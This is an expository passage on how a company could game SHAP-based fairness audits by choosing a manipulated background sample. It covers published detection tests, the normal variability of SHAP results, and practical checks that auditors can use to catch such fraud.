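False background data do the most harm in an audit where one company supplies both the model and the data. Laberge and colleagues give an example in which a company wants to score job applicants with a model, and an auditor wants to know whether the model relies on sex. The auditor can get the model's score for any row but cannot look inside the model. The company keeps its dataset private.

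The auditor first asks for the model's score on every row of the dataset, along with each person's sex. This reveals any gap between the average scores of men and women without exposing other personal details. If women score lower, the company might reply that its model doesn't use sex and that the gap comes from something relevant to the job, such as muscular strength. The auditor can't check this claim from average scores alone. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with two perfectly accurate models that both treat the groups unequally. One uses the sensitive feature directly, and that feature's attribution is −1. The other uses only a correlated feature, so the sensitive feature's attribution is 0.

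The auditor therefore uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features, with the women as the inputs and the men as the background. The attributions, averaged over all pairs of a woman and a man, add up to the women's mean score minus the men's. If sex has a large negative attribution, the company is not allowed to deploy the model. This calculation needs complete rows, so to protect privacy and limit cost, the two sides agree that the company will send only a sample from each group. The company picks the samples, so it has a chance to cheat.

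An auditor who reruns SHAP on the supplied rows will not expose the fraud. An attribution depends on the model, the inputs and the background, so using the same three reproduces the company's numbers, apart from estimation error. If the file has more than 100 rows, the SHAP library may sample 100 of them at random, but these still come from the company's file. The attributions also add up correctly, as they do for any background. A matching result shows that the company reported its calculation accurately, but not where the rows came from.

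### Testing the supplied rows

The auditor in this scenario has the scores for the whole dataset. Laberge and colleagues have the auditor run the model on the supplied rows and compare those scores with the full list, using two statistical tests for each group.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the supplied rows with a random sample of the same size that the auditor draws from the full list. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores. The Wald test compares means:

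W = (m − μ) / (σ/√M),

where m is the mean score on the M supplied rows, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the full data. A value of W far from 0 is unlikely if the company sampled at random.

The auditor runs four tests, each at a significance level of 1.25%, so that an honest company has at most about a 5% chance of failing at least one. Laberge and colleagues checked this with 1,000 repeated draws of honest samples and found false alarm rates between 3.8% and 5.0%. The tests are not very sensitive, though. With 200 rows per group, the cumulative curves must differ by about 0.16, or the means by about 0.18 standard deviations, before the auditor can object.

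Laberge and colleagues used these tests in the main independent trial of Baniecki and Biecek's genetic algorithm. They began with 6,000 simulated applicants for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. In the simulation, past employers had hired 73% of the men and 11% of the women. After about 90 iterations, the tests consistently detected the altered background. The smallest absolute attribution for sex that the algorithm reached undetected was about 0.05.

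They then attacked random forests and XGBoost models trained on real data. On Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank) and Communities (US communities and their crime rates), the tests detected the changes quickly. On Adult, a set of US census records, the tests detected the changes less often, but the attack also achieved little, reducing the sensitive feature's attribution by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours.

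Laberge and colleagues blame the unrealistic rows that the algorithm produces. The model's scores on these rows are unpredictable, so the distribution of scores drifts away from the real one. They suspect that having many features, as Marketing (20) and Communities (98) do, makes this worse. In the partial dependence experiments, extra features usually made the explanation easier to change. More features may therefore help an attacker change the explanation but make the change harder to hide.

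Laberge and colleagues describe the detection of the genetic algorithm as systematic, which is too strong for the Adult dataset. In the trial, the auditor also has a full list of scores, which both tests require, whereas Baniecki and Biecek assumed an auditor without the original data. Laberge and colleagues also found manipulated samples that their tests did not detect, so a sample that passes may still have been manipulated.

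### Differences without deceit

An auditor needs to know how much SHAP results vary without manipulation before accusing a company of fraud. Yuan, Liu and colleagues measured this in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* (2022), using MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care admissions. They trained a neural network to predict which patients would die. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds from the training data and explained the predictions for the same 13,476 admissions each time.

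| | 100 rows | 500 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance for age | 153 | 22 | 11 |
| Variance for heart rate | 27 | 9 | 5 |
| Variance for systolic blood pressure | 271 | 44 | 24 |
| Overlap between rankings | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Agreement in exact order | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The variances are sums over all the admissions. Since an attribution is an average over the background rows, using ten times as many rows should cut its variance to roughly a tenth. The variances for the 21 variables actually fell by factors of 5 to 23.

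Yuan and colleagues compared rankings by dividing each into quarters. The overlap score measures how much two rankings agree on which variables belong in each quarter. The order score is the fourth root of the share of neighbouring pairs that match, so it is higher than the share itself. A user can therefore trust a variable's rough position more than its exact rank. The second quarter of the ranking was the least stable, with an overlap of 0.79 at 100 rows, compared with 0.90 for the top quarter and 0.95 for the bottom. Chance is a plausible explanation if a sensitive feature moves a few places in the middle of the list.

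Yuan and colleagues studied one dataset and one neural network, and their rankings combine thousands of admissions. Explanations of single predictions can vary much more. Hwang and colleagues describe a credit applicant whom a model rejected with high confidence. Two SHAP runs on the same model and applicant shared none of their top three features. Some of this kind of variation comes from SHAP's other sampling rather than from the background, because the random seed did not fully control that other sampling.

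Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing random rows with cluster centres, which summarise groups of similar rows. Repeated runs then agreed more closely, but their results could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. So an unrepresentative background can still give stable results.

An honest analyst may also choose a different comparison group. *Do Not Explain Without Context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021), which Baniecki and Biecek co-wrote, argues that an explanation has little value unless the reader knows which data it refers to. In one example, a goalkeeper's reflexes raise his estimated market value when he is compared with all footballers or all goalkeepers, but lower it when he is compared with only the most valuable goalkeepers.

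They show that changing the background data can reverse a feature's attribution even in a simple linear model, in which a credit score is 5/3 times wages plus 2/3 times savings. Their text appears to swap wages and savings, because the reported results require a customer with wages of 40 and savings of 35. Customers who repaid average 75 in wages and 60 in savings, and those who defaulted average 25 and 40. If 80% of all customers defaulted, the overall averages are 35 and 44. With all customers as the background, the customer's attributions are +8.3 for wages and −6 for savings. With only those who repaid as the background, they are −58.3 and −16.7. Both explanations are correct, but wages help the customer in the first and are the main obstacle in the second.

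Woźnica and colleagues conclude that an auditor should specify exactly which data to use. They recommend the training data and suggest checking the explanation on several datasets. *RelShap* notes that the choice between the training data and the full dataset should matter little if the two have the same distribution. But specifying the training data does not protect an auditor who has to rely on the company to identify those data.

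Other differences come from the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns audits for proxy discrimination, in which a model uses something like a postcode as a substitute for race. If postcode and income are strongly correlated, postcode might rank third in importance after one training run and eighth after another. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the verdict on such a pair of features is close to a coin flip, and recommends training several models and combining their explanations. This is a serious problem for conclusions about a company's training method, but it matters less for conclusions about what one deployed model does, because that model stays the same and an outside auditor usually can't retrain it anyway.

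Auditors who cannot query the deployed model sometimes build an imitation of it. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) compares several imitations of Amazon's product recommendation system that had similar accuracy. SHAP ranked the features differently for each one, so an auditor who explains an imitation may learn little about the original.

### When the parties' interests conflict

Because many explanations are defensible, the provider has considerable freedom to choose among them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom makes explanations such as SHAP unsuitable wherever the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. For example, a bank that has refused a loan has no incentive to give the applicant grounds for a complaint.

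The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data, and any of these choices can change the result without obvious fraud. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest that made the same prediction in 94% of cases. Their SHAP explanations differed for a patient who received the same prediction from both models. In another example, with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues changed the reference data from one group to everyone, and nearly all the credit moved from one feature to the other.

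Their central point is that there is no uniquely correct explanation to compare with the bank's. Even an examiner with the source code and training data could check only that the bank had used a recognised method properly, and would struggle to show that another reasonable choice of reference data was the right one. The argument is convincing when nobody has agreed on a comparison group beforehand. If the law or the auditor fixes the group, the bank has less freedom, and substituting other rows clearly breaks the rules.

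Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner needs to query the model even to check that an explanation relates to it. They say that once she can do that, she should ignore the explanation and test the model's decisions directly on data she chooses, for example with fairness measures such as the difference in acceptance rates between groups. But those measures can't show whether the gap in Laberge and colleagues' audit comes from sex itself or from strength, which is the question there.

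A more direct test is to change only the sex column and see what happens to the score:

D = average over the rows of [f(row with sex set to female) − f(row with sex set to male)].

If a lender explains a woman's rejection by comparing her only with other women, the SHAP attribution for sex is zero, even if the model would score her differently as a man. An auditor can detect such a difference by changing only her recorded sex and scoring her again. The auditor should look at the individual differences in score as well as their average, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.

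However, D is also the difference between two points on a partial dependence curve. Baniecki and Biecek changed the apparent role of sex in the heart-disease example by altering other columns, and the same altered rows would distort the result of this test. Like SHAP, the test needs rows that the auditor trusts. It would also miss discrimination through a proxy, and a model that switches its behaviour on artificial rows could evade it. These conclusions follow from the formula, not from an experiment. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that such a test may resemble an explanation method, but the important point for them is that the examiner designs and runs it.

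They also accept that explanations are useful for debugging and scientific research, where everyone has the same goal. Woźnica and colleagues likewise recommend them for exploring a model once the analyst has a precise question. Learning that a model depends heavily on a patient's record number is useful to its developer, even if a dishonest company could misuse the same tool. The developer still faces unstable results, and can use Baniecki and Biecek's search to see how much perturbing the background data can change an explanation. Interests can also conflict inside a company, for example when a team needs an internal reviewer's approval to launch its product.

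### Checks for an auditor

Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists no defence against false background data. Laberge and colleagues' tests can detect some altered backgrounds but do not recover the correct explanation. An auditor can improve on these tests by combining several checks, though nobody in the studies described here has tried most of them against this attack.

The most useful precaution is for the auditor to choose the background data, ideally from a source outside the company. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies fairness audits in which auditors check a platform's answers using their own labelled data. It stresses that the auditor must keep those data private.

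If only the company has suitable data, the auditor can ask it to number the rows, then choose at random which rows to receive. In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, the auditor already has a score for every row, so each row the company delivers should produce the score the auditor has for it. Comparing the scores would expose many alterations without any statistics, but not those that leave the score the same. This check is an inference from the set-up, and it fails if the company invented the whole dataset.

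When the company has already chosen the sample, the auditor can check whether random sampling would plausibly have produced it. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) study this in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* for samples that make a fairness measure look better than it is. In their setup, a supervisory authority with access to the full dataset draws many random samples of the same size and measures how far each lies from the full data. If the company's sample lies farther away than 95% of them, the authority treats it as suspicious. Lafargue and colleagues tested the approach on fairness measures, not on SHAP, and some manipulated samples can still pass.

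An auditor should compare the inputs as well as the model's outputs. In the product example, the model's output is 0 on every row of both backgrounds, but switching backgrounds moves all the credit from one feature to the other. Laberge and colleagues' tests compare only outputs, so they would detect no difference. Comparing the second column would reveal the difference immediately. In other cases the auditor would also have to compare combinations of columns, which is difficult with a few hundred rows and many features.

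An auditor can repeat SHAP with several trusted backgrounds to see how much the results vary without manipulation. Yuan and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues tested this repetition as a way to measure instability; using it to detect fraud is an inference. Suppose the auditor draws 19 random backgrounds from trusted data, each the same size as the company's. If the company's background is also a random draw from that data, the chance that it gives the sensitive feature a smaller attribution than all 19 is one in 20. With 99 backgrounds, it is one in 100. Backgrounds drawn from the company's own sample would not provide a reliable comparison, because if that sample was manipulated, they would tend to reproduce the same false result.

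The auditor should keep the exact background rows, a note of how they were chosen, the random seed, and the software and model versions. This record cannot prove that the rows are genuine, but anyone who later obtains the original data can use it to repeat the calculation and find any discrepancy. Baniecki and Biecek suggest a public catalogue of harms and near misses from using explanation methods, modelled on the AI Incident Database.
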